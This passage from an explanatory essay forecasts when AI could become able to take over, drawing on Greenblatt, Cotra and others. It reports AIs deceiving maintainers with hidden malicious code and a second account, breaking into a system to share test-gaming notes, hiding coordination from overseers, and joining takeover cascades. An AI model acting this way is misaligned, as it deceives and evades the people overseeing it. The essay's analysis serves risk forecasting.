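| Takeover level falls by 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 91% |
| Takeover level rises by 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 67% |

The last two rows address the model's largest omission, that the takeover level T changes with automation and with the defenders' AI. If T keeps rising as long as AI improves, no single distribution can describe it, and a forecaster would have to predict the attacker's lead instead.

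The model also treats the soft limit as fixed and capability as a single number. The 81% figure is not the probability of a takeover, because it leaves out whether AI would attempt one, whether people would stop developing AI first, and how long AI would take to become capable enough.

Even so, we can use the model to see which evidence would change the answer most. If AI reached top-expert level and was still improving, we would know that L is above 0, and the probability would rise from 81% to about 90%. Halving the uncertainty about the soft limit, without changing its mean, would raise the probability to 92%, whereas halving the uncertainty about the takeover level would raise it only to 83%. With these numbers, the soft limit has more effect than the takeover level on whether AI can ever take over, but less effect on when it can.

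### Warning time

The most recognisable warning would probably be AI that can do AI research without people. The warning time would then depend on how much more capable AI must become to reach the takeover level, and how fast it improves. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute normally grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude (15-fold) a year. His median estimate for the first year after full automation of AI research is 6 orders of magnitude, if developers go as fast as they can.

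| Distance from automated AI research to the takeover level | Warning at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year | Warning at 6 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 10 months | 2 months |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 2 years 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 5 years | 1 year |

If the takeover level is lower than the level needed to automate AI research, people get no warning of this kind. Even if it is higher, they may not notice when the warning time begins. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls the first stage of automation "adequacy", the point at which AI could just barely make progress in a field without any people. She thinks AI research was already very close to adequacy in 2026, and would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had passed that point. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AI that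 could barely do it.

Warning time is useful only if people use it. AI companies say they would use AI for safety work during this period. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra recorded in October 2025, notes that none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to safety. A company that used all its AI to build better AI would shorten its own warning time.

### Greenblatt's dates

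Greenblatt is one of the few forecasters to have estimated when a takeover would become possible separately from when AI would reach human level. In early 2025, he gave a median date of January 2030, and a 25% chance by January 2027, for AI that helps AI research as much as making a company's staff work ten times faster. His median estimate for AI that could automate virtually all remote work was 1.5 years after that. Two years after the tenfold gain, he expected AI to be so capable that "immediate AI takeover is very plausible" unless people took countermeasures.

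We can estimate where he placed the takeover level from the half-year between the last two milestones. Half a year is 0.6 orders of magnitude at the normal rate of progress and 3 at his rate for the first year of automated research. He therefore seems to have expected takeover to become plausible soon after AI could do most remote work, within the range of the illustration above. This estimate is rough because "very plausible" may mean less than a 50% chance of success, and because automating remote workers is easier than beating the best expert in every field.

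Greenblatt's later forecasts use other milestones. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE is software engineering), he borrows Cotra's idea of "parity". AI reaches parity in a field when firing all the people in it would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. His median was early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to win wars and to maintain and improve AI, including mining and manufacturing.

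In August 2026, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. He expected that around 2033, AI would be able to learn any job by doing it, as a person would, and then do it better than any human. He gave no new date for the takeover level.

Subtracting these dates overestimates the warning time. Greenblatt expected AI to go from parity in AI research to top-expert level in about 1.75 years, though his median dates for the two were around 3.5 years apart. Suppose each of two stages has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both are quick, so the median for finishing both is 11 years. The median finishing dates are therefore ten years apart, even though the second stage will probably take only one. In August, Greenblatt's medians for fully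 automated AI research and for AI that beats every human at any job were two or three years apart, but he said he would expect the second within about a year of seeing the first.

These dates are also unstable. During 2025 Greenblatt roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In early 2026 he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a bit below 30%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo also moved his forecast earlier, from a median of late 2029 to mid-2028, for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

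### Other estimates of the two levels

On the podcast, Patel asked Greenblatt for the chance, across all scenarios, of something that "we would categorize as takeover by 2040", if people were still around to recognise it. Greenblatt answered "around 35 or 40%". That figure depends on whether AI becomes able to take over, whether it tries and whether people stop it. He must therefore put a higher probability on AI being able to take over by then, unless he expects many lucky wins by AIs below the takeover level.

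Greenblatt also estimates when AI would become too capable to control. He imagines that six orders of magnitude after AI research is automated, there are 20 million AI copies, each 200 times as fast as a person and about six standard deviations better than the best humans. He thinks people could probably not control them with fairly ordinary methods unless people already had trustworthy AI much better than today's. If the AIs were four standard deviations better than the best humans, and developers strictly limited their speed and number, control might just barely be possible. But an AI that people can't control may still be below the takeover level, since it might escape and still lose. Greenblatt also thinks extra ability might help much less only a little above the human range, in which case six standard deviations would matter less than it seems.

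Cotra prefers to forecast when a self-sufficient AI population will exist, which is easier to define than takeover. As she describes it in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, the population includes the chips, power stations and robots it depends on, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Her estimate is more useful for forecasting extinction than takeover.

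Cotra accepts that AI might gain secure control while people still did essential physical work, so a takeover could come before AI is self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests forecasting easier ones, such as how many people a given AI population would still need and whether they would have to be experts. Keeping a thousand labourers following instructions would be much easier for an AI than keeping a million engineers cooperating.

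Cotra's later forecasts include a point at which a takeover would be "trivial", when people throughout the industries that make and run AI slow production so much that removing them would raise output. By then, she expects every country to depend on a fully automated military. Her median date for parity in those industries, an earlier stage, was mid-2032. She warns that when forecasts are only a few years ahead, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives, so a few years' difference between two forecasters may come entirely from their definitions.

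Fewer estimates bear on the soft limit. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on major global problems, predicts in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) that AI will either reach AGI by around 2030 or slow down significantly. It defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, and puts the chance of reaching it by 2035 above 50%. Progress would slow because the supply of money, chips and researchers can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

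This forecasts when growth in resources will slow, not a maximum level of capability. If spending and hardware stopped growing but algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. A takeover level 3 orders of magnitude away would then be six years off instead of two and a half. The slowdown would prevent a takeover only if better algorithms also became too hard to find.

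### Gradual and sudden crossing

How suddenly AI crosses the takeover level depends on how fast its power grows, not only on how fast its test scores rise. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. Adding a little more uranium can raise the average slightly above one, and the reaction then grows explosively, even though the individual neutrons haven't changed.

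They think something similar happened in human evolution. Human brains grew gradually and are similar in structure to chimpanzee brains, only three or four times as large, yet humans went to the moon. AI models can quickly grow by that much. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4, released four years later, has about 1.8 trillion according to an unofficial estimate.

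The comparison shows that smooth growth can have abrupt effects, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know what made the difference for humans. They also note that language and science might not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. They give a reason not to rely on the crossing being gradual, but their argument that superintelligence would be fatal doesn't require it to be sudden.

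A population of AIs could also cross the level suddenly without any of them becoming more capable. Greenblatt imagines AIs already at work throughout the economy and the military, where one starts a takeover and the others judge that it is a good time to join. If each AI that joins brings in 0.9 others on average, one rebel leads to a group of about ten, but if each brings in 1.1, the group can keep growing until few AIs are left to recruit. A small change in how readily AIs follow one another could therefore turn a minor incident into a takeover, and no capability test would detect that change.

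Patel doubts that billions of AIs from different companies would join in a takeover. Greenblatt replies that models inherit traits from earlier models through their training data. He says Google DeepMind found that its models constantly described themselves as failures, and that removing every example of this from the data for one stage of training did not stop it. This is better evidence for coordination within one company's family of models than for coordination between rivals' models, though Greenblatt adds that companies might let their AIs share memories.

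If AI gradually reaches the level of capability needed to take over, smaller disasters will probably happen first. Patel expects society to react if, for example, an AI kills 1,000 people to raise a company's profits. Greenblatt thinks serious incidents are likely but may not lead to a real solution. A company could train its AI not to repeat the behaviour people noticed, which would make incidents rarer but more severe. The United States and China might each see that the problem remained and continue anyway for fear of falling behind. Gradual progress therefore gives people more chances to stop, but they still have to agree on what the incidents mean.

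### What the absence of a takeover tells us

AI has not taken over so far, but this is only weak evidence that it never could. Suppose that in the model above, today's AI is at −2, two orders of magnitude below top-expert level. The model gives a 6.7% chance that the takeover level is even lower. If any AI able to take over would already have done so, we can rule out that possibility. But the probability that L exceeds T falls only from 81% to 80%, because the takeover level was already very likely to be above today's AI. If today's AI is further below top-expert level, the probability falls even less.

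We also can't assume that such an AI would have tried. If there was only a 10% chance that it would have attempted a takeover and succeeded, the 6.7% falls only to 6.1%. An AI that didn't want power wouldn't try, and neither would one that wanted power but expected to lose. Greenblatt describes AIs that use a shared memory people can't read to tell later AIs to wait. While they waited, the record would look the same as if they were harmless.

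A selection effect also limits what the absence of past takeovers can tell us. If a takeover killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it, so living people will always find that no such takeover has happened. The absence of takeovers that leave survivors is more informative, because people would be alive to observe them.

The limited evidence in the record can also go out of date, because it comes from a world where people run nearly all armies, mines and power stations.

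Smaller unauthorised actions are more informative. According to Greenblatt, during a UK AI Security Institute hacking test, a Mythos model offered a public software project a useful fix with malicious code hidden in it. The project's maintainer noticed the code and refused the fix. The model then created a second account to insist that the code was harmless, and failed again. Patel describes another case from 2026, in which AIs inside OpenAI broke into a software management system and used it to leave one another notes about how to do well on tests. People took more than a month to discover this.

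In the first case, the AI was willing to deceive people but not good enough at it. In the second, AIs cooperated in secret for weeks to pursue a minor goal. If later models hide such actions for longer or succeed at them more often, they are probably getting closer to the takeover level. Cotra also suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency, since an AI that tried to take over would need to depend less on people.
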